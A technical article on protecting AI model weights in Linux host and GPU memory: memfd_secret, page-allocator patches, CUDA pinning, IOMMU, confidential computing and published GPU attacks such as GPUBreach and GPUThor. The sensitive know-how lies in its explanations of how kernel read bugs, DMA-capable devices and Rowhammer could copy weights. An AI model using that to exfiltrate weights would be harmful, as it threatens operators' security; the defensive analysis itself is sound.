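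The patches don't reduce the number of page faults, however. Jackman adapted a patch by Roy so that the page cache's general code unmaps memfd_secret's pages, and that code still handles only 4 KiB pages. Filling a 100 GiB buffer would still take 26,214,400 faults, though each would be much faster than before. Programs would not have to change, because the system call stays the same. Drivers still could not pin the pages.

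The design also needs whole free blocks. On a server that has run for a long time, free memory may be scattered, and the kernel then has to move other pages together before it can unmap a block. It can't yet move pages in unmapped blocks, so a large hidden pool makes it harder for everything else on the machine to get whole free blocks.

Yang's plan to rebuild huge mappings would need some adjustment to work with Jackman's code. That code relies on split mappings staying split to guarantee that the kernel never enters an endless chain of allocations, in which it needs a new page table to allocate a page table.

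### Zeroing a page that has no kernel address

A page from an unmapped block may still hold its previous owner's data, so the kernel has to zero it before a program can use it. memfd_secret currently zeroes the page before unmapping it. In the new design the page already has no direct-map address, so the kernel zeroes it through the mermap, a short-lived mapping that Jackman also developed for ASI.

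Jackman makes room for these mappings by extending an address region that x86 kernels already keep for each process. Only the core that made a mapping may use it, so the kernel can't move the running thread to another core until the thread has finished with the mapping.

According to *Leading items* (2026), LWN's report on a kernel developers' summit in May, the kernel flushes the TLB before it reuses a mermap address, not when it removes the mapping. Other cores may therefore keep stale translations, which become a leak if the kernel gives the page to another process before flushing them. Jackman made this kind of mistake in an earlier version. Developers at the summit suggested using the kernel's automatic lock checker to catch such errors, or marking each page that needs a flush, but no spare bits remain for the mark.

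Version 3 moves zeroing from the page allocator to the page cache, where the process that will own the page is known. It zeroes every secret page after allocating it and again before freeing it. The kernel normally zeroes ordinary memory only once, so a 100 GiB secret buffer requires an extra 100 GiB of writes, as it already does under the current memfd_secret.

The change should also end the brief exposure that now occurs when the kernel frees a secret page, because Jackman's allocator would keep the page out of the direct map until the kernel had erased it. This is an inference from the design, and no published test confirms it.

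The mermap needs more flushing on Arm processors than on x86, because Arm's rules for changing page tables require a flush on all the process's cores. Jackman hopes that Arm's hardware support will keep the overhead low. The new region exists only for x86 so far.

### The Firecracker benchmark

The best measurement of what the pools save comes from tests of Firecracker, Amazon's program for running small virtual machines. Its developers want to remove the virtual machines' memory from the host's direct map. Jackman used Firecracker's performance tests to measure how long the host took to fill a new virtual machine's memory with write calls. He ran each version 30 times on an Intel Sapphire Rapids server.

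| Version | Average time | Fastest and slowest run |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker's patches, with a flush for each removal | 1.04 seconds | 1.02 and 1.10 seconds |
| The same patches with Jackman's allocator and mermap | 313 milliseconds | 299 and 343 milliseconds |
| The same patches with no flushes at all | 326 milliseconds | 308 and 333 milliseconds |

The last row is an unsafe version that shows the best possible result. Jackman's version matches it, and he attributes his version's slightly better average to noise. The difference between the first and last rows suggests that flushes took about 70% of the original time, and the new allocator eliminated nearly all of that.

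Jackman doesn't give the virtual machine's memory size, so we can't calculate the time per page from the results. If it had 1 GiB of memory and the kernel flushed once for every 4 KiB, each flush took about 2.7 microseconds. With 4 GiB, each took about 0.7 microseconds. Both times are close to the range in the earlier table, which somewhat supports the assumptions but does not confirm them.

The benchmark used an earlier version of the patches and prototype code that connects guest_memfd to the new allocator. It also filled memory differently from a program loading weights into secret memory. A virtual machine's host can copy a lot of data in one write call, but memfd_secret files have no write function, so the serving program takes a page fault for every 4 KiB. The 70% saving therefore can't be applied directly to a 100 GiB secret buffer. The test also doesn't show how much the flushes slowed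 other programs on the server, which may matter as much as the waiting time if several models share a machine.

### Why virtual machines' memory is still in the direct map

An operator who runs a model inside a virtual machine could hide its weights from the host without changing the serving program, if the host removed all of the virtual machine's memory from its direct map. In July 2024, Roy began posting guest_memfd patches that add an option for this, and Nikita Kalyazin and Takahiro Itazuri of Amazon have continued the work.

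Hansen's doubts about small mappings were an early obstacle, and TLB flushes were another. In September 2025, Roy proposed a setting that would skip the flush after each removal. Hansen called this "a massive can of worms" and wanted developers to agree on something that worked before deliberately breaking it. Jackman (2025) replied a month later that his work on the page allocator might solve the problem. The April 2026 version of the series still flushed the TLB at every removal and could do so twice on some processors, according to Kalyazin's patch description, quoted in Jackman (2026, *set_memory*).

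Corbet mentions an objection unrelated to speed. Administrators can load KVM as a kernel module, and the memory-management developers don't want to give modules the power to change the direct map.

The disagreement in spring 2026 was about what should control when a page is hidden. In the patches, guest_memfd controlled this for each page. Christopherson thought this would lead to confusing rules that varied between users of the feature. For example, with the write calls that Amazon planned to add, a program could have written to each page only once, because the page would be removed from the direct map as soon as the first write finished. He wanted a complete plan for how the parts would fit together before anyone merged them.

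Itazuri (2026), in *KVM: guest_memfd: Add flag to remove from direct map*, accepted the criticism in May. In the new design, the page cache removes a page from the direct map when the page enters the cache and restores it when the page leaves, so the kernel can always assume that such a page has no direct-map address. Jackman's version of Roy's memfd_secret patch follows the same rule.

In the same discussion in July, Jackman explained a new problem that the rule created. A page is already hidden by the time a virtual machine first touches it, so guest_memfd can no longer zero it in the usual way. He proposed zeroing the page through the mermap and flushing the stale translations when guest_memfd frees it.

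The option doesn't work with TDX and SNP, the Intel and AMD technologies that encrypt a virtual machine's memory. Jackman at first saw little value in hiding memory that the host can't decrypt. Christopherson pointed out that such a virtual machine also shares some unencrypted memory with the host, and that hiding this memory would protect it against other attackers. He didn't insist on immediate support, but he wanted the design to leave room for it.

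The developers then had to choose whether Jackman would first finish the allocator, with memfd_secret as its only user, or a slow version for virtual machines that he could speed up later. He preferred to start with the allocator, even though it meant adding a lot of complexity to "optimise secretmem", which he wrote "nobody cares about". On 10 July, Stoakes (2026) wrote that this order seemed fine to him and appeared to be the consensus.

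Version 3 of the allocator series, posted 16 days later, also includes the mermap, presumably because secret pages need zeroing too. It has 26 patches and adds nearly 2,800 lines of code. Jackman had already told the May summit that a lack of reviewers was slowing his work, partly because his patch sets were so large. The guest_memfd option will come in a later series, so if the allocator is accepted, programs that hide weights with memfd_secret will benefit before virtual machines do.

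## Can a GPU load weights from hidden memory?

A GPU on a separate card probably can't read weights directly from a memfd_secret buffer. Before the GPU can copy from a program's buffer by DMA, NVIDIA's driver has to pin the buffer, and the kernel's pinning functions return an error for secret memory. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, should still be able to copy the weights in two steps, but the first step puts them back into ordinary memory, probably a few megabytes at a time. Some newer systems may avoid this because their GPUs can use the program's own page tables.

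These conclusions come from source code and documentation. Nobody appears to have published a test of CUDA with secret memory.

### Registering a secret buffer with the GPU driver

A program can have CUDA pin a buffer that it already owns by calling cudaHostRegister. A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *cudaHostRegister() and cudaHostRegisterIoMemory for accessing 3rd-part PCIe device*, includes a kernel crash log that suggests where this call ends up. The crash happened in a function from os-mlock.c, a file in NVIDIA's kernel driver. NVIDIA publishes this file in the open-source version of the driver. The listing combines the code in release 555.58.02 of NVIDIA's *os-mlock.c* with the check that Rapoport added to the kernel:

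```
program:
    cudaHostRegister(ptr, size)

NVIDIA's driver:
    make a list with room for one entry per page
    call pin_user_pages for the whole buffer

Linux kernel:
    find the area of the program's memory that contains ptr
    the area belongs to a secret file: return "bad address"

NVIDIA's driver:
    fewer pages pinned than requested:
        release any pages that it did pin
        return "invalid address"
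```

The driver accepts either the whole buffer or none of it. If half of a buffer were ordinary memory and half were secret, the driver would pin the ordinary half, then release it and return an error.

The page-pinning bug that Hildenbrand fixed in 2024 shouldn't change this result on older kernels, because it affected only the fast pinning path, and NVIDIA's driver calls the slower one.

Another function in the same file registers memory that belongs to a different device, such as a video capture card. It accepts only areas that have one of two kernel flags for device memory and similar mappings. memfd_secret sets neither flag, so this function should return an error too.

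An operator who tried to register a secret buffer would probably find a message about it in the kernel log. *cudaMallocHost issues*, a thread on the vLLM forum, describes a different pinning problem that affected ordinary memory. A bug in Linux 6.11 prevented the kernel from pinning more than 2 GB at once, so cudaMallocHost, the CUDA function that allocates pinned memory, failed for larger buffers, and vLLM could not move a model from the GPU to host memory. The log contained "Cannot map memory with base addr", followed by the address. NVIDIA's function for device memory prints this message, so the driver apparently tries that function after pinning fails.

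The closest test with secret memory involved virtual machines. In March 2024, James Gowans of Amazon reported that KVM could not use a memfd_secret buffer as a virtual machine's memory, because KVM also relied on page pinning. But it seemed to work if the host program had touched the pages first. Christopherson (2024) replied that this should not happen, since the fast pinning path is supposed to reject secret pages. Hildenbrand fixed a bug in that check later that month, and the bug may explain what Gowans saw.

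### RDMA and direct file I/O

Weights often reach a server by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network card writes into a program's memory without the CPU copying the data. The program must first register the receiving buffer. The Linux kernel documentation gives RDMA as its standard example of a long-term pin. *Performance regression from ib_umem_get on zone device pages* (Chu, 2025) describes the registration code as a loop that calls the fast pinning function until it has covered the whole buffer. For a secret buffer, the fast path rejects the page and the kernel falls back to the slower path, which returns an error.

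RDMA registration may behave differently on kernels without Hildenbrand's fix, because it uses the code path that had the bug. Registration could succeed for a page that the program had only just touched, and the network card could then write into that page by DMA.

Direct I/O also needs to pin the buffer's pages, so loaders that use it for speed, such as ServerlessLLM, can't simply switch to secret buffers. They could still use direct I/O or RDMA to fetch an encrypted file into ordinary memory, then decrypt it into a secret buffer.

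### CUDA's staging buffer

NVIDIA's *API synchronization behavior* describes how cudaMemcpy, CUDA's standard copy function, copies from memory that the program has not pinned. CUDA first copies the data to staging memory, and the GPU then reads it from there by DMA.

The CPU should be able to copy weights out of a secret buffer, because it can read the buffer through the program's own page tables. NVIDIA doesn't say whether its library or its kernel driver makes the copy, but a driver that used the kernel's user-copy functions would also work. The copy would fail only if CUDA tried to pin the program's buffer for some transfers and had no fallback.

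The staging buffer is ordinary pinned memory, so the weights have direct-map addresses while they are in it. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't give the buffer's size or lifetime. The best public description is a forum answer in *Does pageable memory have higher memory consumption than pinned memory?*. The answerer describes a fairly small, fixed-size buffer, vaguely remembers measuring about 4 MB several years earlier, and expects the size to vary between driver versions. As far as the answerer knows, CUDA allocates the buffer once and keeps it until the driver unloads. Each GPU may have one buffer, or two, one for each direction.

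CUDA probably takes this memory from the program's own address space and has the driver pin it. In *nvproxy*, a developer who posts as luiscape reported that copies from the GPU to unpinned host memory ran at about 5 GB per second in gVisor, Google's sandbox for containers, but at 10.7 GB per second in an ordinary container. A proposed fix restored nearly all of the lost speed by changing the page size only in memory regions that the program passes to NVIDIA's driver for pinning. This suggests that the staging buffer is one of those regions, since otherwise the change would hardly affect copies to unpinned memory. The Linux 6.11 bug suggests the same for cudaMallocHost, which failed when the kernel could not pin enough memory.

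If so, address-space isolation (ASI) would leave CUDA's staging and pinned buffers out of its restricted page tables. This would hide the buffers from most speculative reads, which memfd_secret can't do.

Neither NVIDIA's documentation nor the forum answer mentions clearing the staging buffer, and the function in os-mlock.c that releases pinned pages does not erase them. The last few megabytes of a model therefore probably stay in the buffer until another transfer overwrites them, and after the program exits they stay in free memory until the kernel reuses the pages. A program could try to overwrite them by sending a block of zeroes to the GPU after loading. That would work only if the zeroes passed through the same buffer and filled it, which nobody appears to have checked.

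The program also can't tell exactly when the staging buffer is free. For unpinned memory, cudaMemcpy may return as soon as the data is in the staging buffer, before the GPU has read it. For pinned memory, it returns only after the copy to the GPU has finished, so a program that pins its own buffer can safely erase each piece of the weights when the call returns.

In NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, a program can't register ordinary memory with cudaHostRegister because the GPU has no direct access to the virtual machine's protected memory, according to a forum reply in *Memory Allocation and Data Copy in CC Mode*. The program has to use CUDA's own allocation functions so that the driver can encrypt the data on its way to the GPU, which then reads ciphertext from memory.

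### GPUs that use the program's own page tables

A GPU doesn't always need pinned memory if it can pause on a page fault and retry the access. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the driver can instead copy the necessary page-table entries to the device and remove them whenever the kernel changes the originals. Linux calls its support for this heterogeneous memory management (HMM).

With HMM, a program running on the GPU can use an address from ordinary host memory. If the GPU has no entry for the address, it raises a fault, and NVIDIA's driver calls the kernel function hmm_range_fault, which walks the process's page tables and returns the physical location of each page. The driver enters the location in the GPU's page tables, and the GPU retries the access.

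In Linux 6.18-rc2, hmm_range_fault has no check for secret memory. It rejects memory areas that the program can't read or that carry the kernel's flags for device memory. A secret buffer is readable and has neither flag, and its pages are normal RAM in the program's page tables. The function should therefore return their locations, which the pinning functions don't do.

NVIDIA's side of this path also seems to allow it. An older copy of the driver, from about 2023, applies similar conditions to the areas it accepts, and a secret buffer meets them. According to a comment in the code, some kinds of memory, including file-backed memory, may have to stay in host RAM. Secret memory is file-backed and can't be moved anyway, so the GPU would read it over the PCI Express bus. To load a model, a small GPU program could copy the weights from the secret buffer into the GPU's own memory without the plaintext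 ever entering the direct map.

This conclusion comes from source code and depends on how the operator has configured the machine. In the 2023 copy, NVIDIA enabled HMM by default only for x86 servers, and its driver disables HMM in confidential-computing mode. It's also unclear whether cudaMemcpy would use this path or still copy unpinned memory through the staging buffer.

The driver also turns HMM off on machines where the GPU can look up addresses in the CPU's page tables, such as NVIDIA's Grace-based systems, which connect an Arm CPU and a GPU by a fast link. The GPU sends a virtual address to the translation hardware on the CPU side, which finds the physical page in the program's page tables. If the entry is there, the Linux kernel is not involved in the access.

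A loader has to write the weights into its secret buffer before the GPU can use them, so the page-table entries should already exist and the GPU should be able to read the pages. If the GPU touched a page that the program had not yet used, an older version of NVIDIA's fault-handling code would call pin_user_pages, which would return an error for secret memory.

On Grace-based systems, an operator also has to check that memfd_secret works at all, because it returns an error on some configurations of the Arm kernel. NVIDIA's code for this path can also treat the GPU's memory as a region that Linux manages alongside ordinary RAM, and Linux normally gives such memory direct-map addresses. If it does so here, the kernel can still read the weights after they reach the GPU, and hiding them on the way would achieve much less. This is also an inference from the code.

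### Four ways to load a model

The designs below assume a server with a separate GPU card and the 3.6 GB of Qwen-1.8B.

Ordinarily, the plaintext weights pass through the page cache, the program's buffer and CUDA's staging buffer, and up to two full copies can remain in the direct map after loading.

If the file is encrypted, the program can read the ciphertext into ordinary memory, decrypt it into a secret buffer, and call cudaMemcpy. The secret buffer doesn't have to hold the whole model, because the program can refill it until everything is loaded. A 64 MiB buffer has 16,384 pages, which would take 16 to 82 milliseconds to set up at the assumed 1 to 5 microseconds per page. The only plaintext in the direct map is in the staging buffer.

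A simpler design puts only the decryption key, and the values the encryption library derives from it, in secret memory. The program decrypts the weights a piece at a time into a small pinned buffer from CUDA, copies each piece to the GPU, and erases the buffer before or while it decrypts the next piece. The GPU reads this buffer directly, so the plaintext doesn't pass through CUDA's staging buffer. Decrypting the whole file before copying it would expose all 3.6 GB at once.

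The last design keeps the weights out of host memory. NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* describes how a storage adapter or network card can exchange data with GPU memory over PCI Express. NVIDIA's driver pins the GPU memory with its own functions, so the kernel's rule against pinning secret memory doesn't apply.

| Design | Plaintext weights in the direct map | Amount for Qwen-1.8B | How long |
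|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loading | Page cache, program's buffer, staging buffer | Up to 7.2 GB, plus a few MB | Page cache: until the kernel reuses the memory. Program's buffer: until the program frees it and something overwrites it |
| Encrypted file, secret buffer, CUDA copy | Staging buffer | About 4 MB at a time, if the forum estimate is right | Under a millisecond for each piece at full speed; the last piece until something overwrites it |
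| Only the key in secret memory | Program's pinned buffer | Whatever size the program chooses, such as 64 MB | Until the program erases each piece |
| Direct transfer from storage to GPU | None | None | Not applicable |

The table assumes that nothing else on the machine makes a copy. The 4 MB and the time for each piece are estimates based on the forum answer and on luiscape's measurement of 10.7 GB per second for copies in the opposite direction, from the GPU to the host.

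In both designs that use encrypted files, every weight still passes through ordinary memory, where an attacker with a kernel read bug could try to copy it during loading. The bug's read speed limits how much the attacker can copy. Assuming the bug reads 100 MB per second and the model loads at 10.7 GB per second, the attacker gets at most about 1% of the model per load, or 34 MB of Qwen-1.8B. If a slow disk limits loading to 1 GB per second, the share rises to 10%. The attacker would need to catch many loads to get everything, but the staging buffer probably stays in one place for as long as the program runs, which makes it easier to find again. With ordinary loading, the same attacker could read the whole file from the page cache in 36 seconds, possibly hours after the model had loaded.

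Putting the weights in a secret buffer adds little, because the plaintext has to enter ordinary pinned memory anyway. A program that decrypts directly into its own pinned buffer can erase that buffer afterward, which it can't reliably do with CUDA's internal pinned buffers. It also makes one fewer copy in host memory and avoids a page fault for every 4 KiB of secret memory. Keeping only the key in secret memory is therefore the better choice for most loaders.

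The secret buffer does help if decrypted weights stay in host memory for a long time, as on a server that keeps several models ready in RAM and moves them to the GPU on demand. The direct map would then expose only the few megabytes in transit during each switch and, between switches, whatever was left in the staging buffer. Because the secret buffer would hold every model in full, the operator would have to raise the locked-memory limit and accept the setup time for all those pages.

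Direct transfer exposes the weights least in host memory, but it rules out Linux's disk encryption, which runs on the CPU and can't decrypt data that never passes through host memory. To keep the weights encrypted on disk, the operator needs either an SSD that does its own encryption or a GPU program that decrypts the weights after they arrive. In the second case, the key normally reaches the GPU through ordinary pinned memory, which the program should erase immediately afterwards.

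NVIDIA also requires the two devices to share a PCI Express root complex, the part of the system that connects devices to the CPU and memory. The IOMMU must be off or set to pass addresses through unchanged, because the devices must use the same physical addresses. This removes a limit on what a compromised device can read from host memory, so an operator who protects weights from the kernel this way may expose the server's other data to its devices.

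### What it would take to load from secret memory

Rapoport expected any use that needed kernel access to secret pages to go through an opt-in flag. Loading weights onto a GPU is plausibly such a use, but nobody appears to have proposed such a flag.

A new flag would take only a few lines, but the pinning functions return pages to many kinds of kernel code and cannot restrict how that code uses them. Some callers only pass the physical address to a device, which works without a direct-map entry. Others read or write the page through the direct map and would crash the kernel if the page were secret.

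The guest_memfd patches that Roy began extend the current rule. In a version from March 2026, the kernel returns an error when code tries to pin any page that lacks a direct-map entry, including the pages of a virtual machine whose memory the host has hidden. The developers explain their reasoning in the patch description, a copy of which is on syzbot, Google's service for testing proposed kernel changes. They assume that code which rejects secret memory today does so because it can't handle pages without direct-map entries. The patch covers only the places that already reject secret memory, so hmm_range_fault would presumably still accept it.

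A usable exception would therefore need to let a driver declare that it will use the pages only for DMA. Much of NVIDIA's driver might already comply. The functions in os-mlock.c list, pin and release the pages without reading their contents. Someone would still have to check the rest of the driver, which contains over a million lines of C.

The exception would also have to be narrow, because a flag that allowed all pinning would remove the protection against ptrace and process_vm_read, or crash the kernel when a debugger tried to access the hidden memory.

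If a device can't reach a page, Linux sometimes copies the data to a bounce buffer, and that copy normally goes through the direct map. The HMM code avoids the problem by returning an error for devices that might need such a buffer, and pinning secret memory for DMA would need a similar rule. Direct I/O is harder to allow than GPU access because a file system may need to read the data itself, for example to compute a checksum.

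One common objection to long-term pins, that they prevent the kernel from moving pages, has little force here because secret pages can't move anyway.

The most relevant current work is on virtual machines. A GPU assigned to a virtual machine has to read that machine's memory by DMA, even if the host has no mapping of its own. *CoCo MC* (2025), a set of Linux Plumbers Conference slides about guest_memfd, raises the question of how guest_memfd should manage the IOMMU's mappings when a virtual machine switches pages between private and shared. If guest_memfd managed these mappings itself, a device could access hidden pages without a driver pinning them through the host program's addresses. Until that is possible, a host that hides a virtual machine's memory from its direct map probably can't also give that virtual machine a GPU, because assigning a device normally requires pinning the memory.

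Another approach would use dma-buf, a Linux mechanism for sharing one buffer among several devices. The program passes the drivers a file descriptor instead of an address, and the code that owns the buffer arranges each device's access. *dma-buf*, a patch series from February 2026, would let a program inside a confidential virtual machine allocate memory that devices can read, map it, and pass it to RDMA or GPU drivers. The patches are needed because this memory doesn't work with pin_user_pages. The memory is unencrypted and deliberately shared with the host, so the series doesn't hide anything, but secret memory could use the same method.

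Loading weights from hidden memory would require new code in both memfd_secret and NVIDIA's driver. memfd_secret would have to export its pages as a dma-buf, and the driver would have to accept host memory in that form as the source of a copy. NVIDIA's GPUDirect documentation covers only the reverse, in which a program exports pinned host memory as a dma-buf for other devices. This has been possible on supported hardware since CUDA 13.0, but the exported memory is in the direct map.

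## What can still read the weights through devices and leftover copies?

Removing a page from the direct map doesn't stop a device from reading it by DMA, because only the IOMMU can block that access. Hiding one buffer also doesn't protect other copies of the weights, which may remain in the page cache, in freed memory and, while the model runs, on the GPU. Confidential computing blocks more of these ways to read the weights, but it slows loading and has weaknesses.

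### How a device finds memory

*Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, by Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, describes the bus addresses that devices use, which are a separate kind from virtual and physical addresses. On simple machines, a bus address is the same as the physical address. On others, an IOMMU translates bus addresses through its own tables, and a device can reach a page only if the kernel has made an entry for it in those tables.

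Suppose a serving program keeps its decryption key in secret memory, at physical address 12345000, and an attacker controls the firmware of the server's network card. The kernel has no direct-map address for the page, but the card doesn't need one. If the IOMMU is off or passes addresses through unchanged, the card can request that physical address and receive the key. If the IOMMU is translating addresses, none of its entries lead to that page, so the request fails.

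| What the network card requests | IOMMU translating | IOMMU off or passing addresses through |
|---|---|---|
| A buffer that the card's driver set up for it | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A buffer that a program registered to receive weights by RDMA | Succeeds until the program ends the registration | Succeeds |
| A secret page that holds a key | Fails | Succeeds |
| Weights in the memory of a GPU on the same host | Fails, unless software has opened that memory to the card | Succeeds for the part that the GPU exposes |

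The third row shows an indirect benefit of memfd_secret. Drivers normally pin a program's pages before making IOMMU entries for them, and they can't pin secret pages. Judging from the source code, a secret page should therefore have no IOMMU entry for any device, except perhaps a GPU whose driver copies the program's page-table entries.

The IOMMU doesn't protect a buffer from a device while that device has permission to use it. Miller and colleagues tell driver authors to map a buffer only for as long as the transfer takes. But RDMA buffers stay pinned long-term, so a network card that delivered the weights can read them again until the program ends the registration. Linux can also delay clearing old translations from the IOMMU's cache to save time, so a device keeps access briefly after the driver withdraws it. Two devices behind the same PCI Express switch may be able to exchange data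 without going through the IOMMU, unless the operator has configured the switch to prevent it.

The IOMMU also does not check what a device writes into the buffers it may use. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took control of an NVIDIA RTX A6000 from an unprivileged GPU program. The IOMMU was on, but it had to let the GPU access the buffers shared with NVIDIA's driver. The driver trusted the data in those buffers, and the researchers changed it to gain root on the host. An attacker with root can then take over the program that owns a secret buffer.

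### Ways into GPU memory

Neither memfd_secret nor address-space isolation (ASI) controls who can read the weights on a separate GPU card, where they usually stay much longer than in host memory.

The GPU's kernel driver can still read the weights. It sets up the page tables that keep programs out of each other's GPU memory, and Lin and colleagues describe it as having arbitrary access to GPU memory. An attacker who can run code in the kernel can therefore use or imitate the driver to copy the weights back to the host.

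The CPU can also reach GPU memory through a window in the machine's physical address space, called a PCI BAR. When a driver needs the window, the kernel gives it a virtual address outside the direct map. An attacker could then use a kernel read bug to read whatever the window exposes, and how much it exposes depends on the driver. According to NVIDIA, the window is at least 256 MB on its older Kepler GPUs and 16 GB or more on some data center models. A 16 GB window could expose all of Qwen-1.8B at once.

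Other devices can use the same window. With GPUDirect RDMA, a network card reads and writes GPU memory by sending requests to the window's addresses, as it would for host memory. NVIDIA's nvidia-peermem module gives InfiniBand cards this access. The network card that wrote the weights may therefore be able to read them back.

That access often outlasts the transfer. Pinning GPU memory can take milliseconds, so NVIDIA advises developers to keep it pinned and release it later, for example when the total amount pinned passes a threshold. If the program frees the memory or exits, NVIDIA's driver calls a function in the network card's driver that must stop the transfers and give up the pages, but persistent pins have no such function. An operator who needs direct transfers only for loading should check that the software releases the pins afterwards. An operator who doesn't use direct transfers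 can leave nvidia-peermem unloaded.

Another program sharing the GPU may also be able to read the weights. In the same *GPUBreach* work, the attacking program gained access to all of the GPU's memory using Rowhammer, in which rapid accesses to one row of memory flip bits in neighboring rows. The researchers read another process's cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model. They tested a GDDR6 card with error correction off, which they found was the default setting at two cloud providers that rent out such cards. They expected error correction to stop this attack, though not every possible version of it.

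A later attack from the same university, GPUThor, works with error correction on. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, it gave an ordinary program root access to the host on four NVIDIA workstation cards. With error correction off, a takeover took 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours using older methods. In a notice on 21 August 2026, NVIDIA recommended using error correction and the IOMMU together, monitoring error reports and restricting untrusted programs. The researchers also advise against sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust each other, and they say a complete fix needs new hardware. They planned to publish their code on 15 November.

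The danger to large models is less clear. The GPUs that serve them mostly use a different type of memory, HBM, in which the researchers found no bit flips. However, one press report says the takeover could still work on NVIDIA's older A100 server GPU. *GPUThor* (Root, 2026), an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls the attack "partially effective". An operator can avoid the attack by giving each model its own GPU and running no one else's code on it.

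### Data that GPUs left behind

A program can also read GPU memory that another program has finished with, if nothing clears it in between. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* reports that the company's Linux drivers did not adequately clear global memory, the GPU's main memory, so a malicious program could read what an earlier program on the same GPU had left there. That could include model weights, which are normally in global memory.

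Linux 6.10 fixed the flaw, and AMD released a fixed driver for its Radeon cards in May 2025. AMD lists its Instinct MI100 data center GPU as unaffected and doesn't believe the flaw affects products that use ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA. The risk is therefore mainly to people who run models on Radeon cards with older software.

The better-known case is LeftoverLocals, which the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024. The flaw leaked data from local memory, a small, fast area that a GPU program uses for its current calculations. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) shows that this data was enough to follow another user's conversation with a language model. Local memory is far too small to hold a model, so the flaw exposes prompts and answers more than weights.

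AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes an operating mode that clears this memory between programs and stops them from running in parallel. The mode is off by default because it can slow down a shared GPU, so an administrator has to turn it on. AMD provides it for the MI210, MI250 and MI300 GPUs, among others. The researchers' paper, also called *LeftoverLocals*, reports that NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that the flaw did not affect their GPUs. It suggests that earlier research into leaks on NVIDIA GPUs may have alerted the company to the problem.

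Trail of Bits also warned that a program's attempt to clear its own memory may fail. Compilers remove writes to memory that the program never reads again, which can include the zeroes meant to erase a secret. The same can happen in host memory, so a loader written in C should erase its buffers with a function such as explicit_bzero, which compilers leave in place.

### Copies left in host memory

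An operator who hides one buffer still has to deal with the copies that loading leaves elsewhere.

| Copy | Measure that removes it |
|---|---|
| Page cache | Keep the file encrypted, so that only ciphertext enters the cache; otherwise have the kernel drop the file's pages after loading |
| The program's own pinned buffer | Overwrite it before freeing it |
| CUDA's staging buffer | No reliable measure while the program runs; after it exits, the kernel can erase the pages as it frees them |
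| Core dump of the program | Set the core-dump size limit to zero, or exclude the buffer from dumps |
| Dump of all memory after a kernel crash | Turn off kdump, or filter what it saves |
| CPU caches | Overwrite the buffer; keep the kernel's existing cache flushes on |

The kernel drops a file's pages from the cache when a program requests it with posix_fadvise, but it skips pages that any program still has mapped. A loader that maps the weights file must unmap it first. If the weights are in /dev/shm, the loader has to delete the file instead.

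Dropping a page does not erase it, so a kernel read bug, a device or a crash dump can still expose the old contents until the kernel reuses the page. The boot option init_on_free makes the kernel fill every page with zeroes when freeing it. This erases weights left in freed pages from the page cache, the program's buffers and, after the program exits, CUDA's staging buffer. The extra writes slow the whole machine.

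Unlike secret memory, a program's ordinary pinned buffer goes into core dumps unless the program excludes it with madvise. CUDA can also dump GPU memory when code on the GPU fails, but only if the operator turns this on. When the kernel itself crashes, the usual dump tool, makedumpfile, can skip free pages, the page cache and programs' data. It would probably still save a staging buffer that the GPU driver had allocated as kernel memory, because developers need kernel memory to diagnose a crash. Turning off kdump avoids this, but leaves the operator with much less information about why a server failed.

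The CPU caches are less of a concern because the CPU keeps them consistent with RAM, so overwriting a buffer also replaces its cached copies. Traces can remain in the core's internal buffers, but the kernel's existing flushes clear them on processors with known flaws.

### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing takes a different approach. Instead of hiding pages from the host's kernel, the CPU encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host never has. The model runs inside the virtual machine, and a GPU with a matching mode extends the protection to its own memory. Before the owner sends the key to the weights, the hardware produces a signed record of the software that the virtual machine started with, a step called attestation. The weights then reach the GPU in this way:

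```
inside the confidential virtual machine:
    the program reads the encrypted weights file
    it decrypts a piece of it into protected memory
    NVIDIA's software encrypts the piece again, for the GPU
    it puts the ciphertext in a buffer that the host can read

GPU:
    reads the ciphertext from the shared buffer by DMA
    decrypts it and stores the weights in its own memory
```

The host's kernel, administrator and devices can find only ciphertext in a confidential virtual machine's protected memory. The weights file must still be encrypted. The virtual machine's disk and network traffic normally passes through memory that the host can read, so plaintext weights would be exposed before they reached protected memory.

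| Who tries to read the weights | Weights in secret memory | Weights in a confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel | Has no direct-map address for them, but can read other copies | Finds ciphertext |
| Host administrator | Can take over the serving program | Can stop the virtual machine but not read its memory |
| Another device on the host | Depends on the IOMMU | Finds ciphertext |
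| Host software that reads GPU memory | Succeeds | Fails by design |
| Kernel bug inside the virtual machine | Can't read secret pages through the direct map | Can read the weights |

The last row matters because the virtual machine's own kernel still has a direct map, and encryption does not protect the weights from software running inside the virtual machine. An operator could use both methods and keep the decryption key in secret memory within the confidential virtual machine.

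Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown from confidential computing on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and Intel's TDX, running each workload with and without protection. In a test of transfer sizes, large encrypted copies to a GPU reached about 10 GB per second. Elsewhere they report 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 without protection, and they don't explain why the two encrypted speeds differ. The encryption runs on one CPU core per GPU, and using 16 threads instead of one cut the speed from 10.2 to 5.4 GB per second.

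| Weights to copy to one GPU | No protection, 51.6 GB per second | Encrypted, 10 GB per second | Encrypted, 3.5 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B, 3.6 GB | 0.07 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 1 second |
| 100 GiB | 2 seconds | 11 seconds | 31 seconds |

These times are calculated from the published speeds and cover only the copy to the GPU. Encryption would add about 9 to 29 seconds for 100 GiB. By the earlier estimate, setting up a secret buffer of that size takes 26 seconds to 2.2 minutes. Encryption would hardly slow loading on a server that reads its weights from a disk at 1 GB per second, as long as the server copied each piece to the GPU while reading the next.

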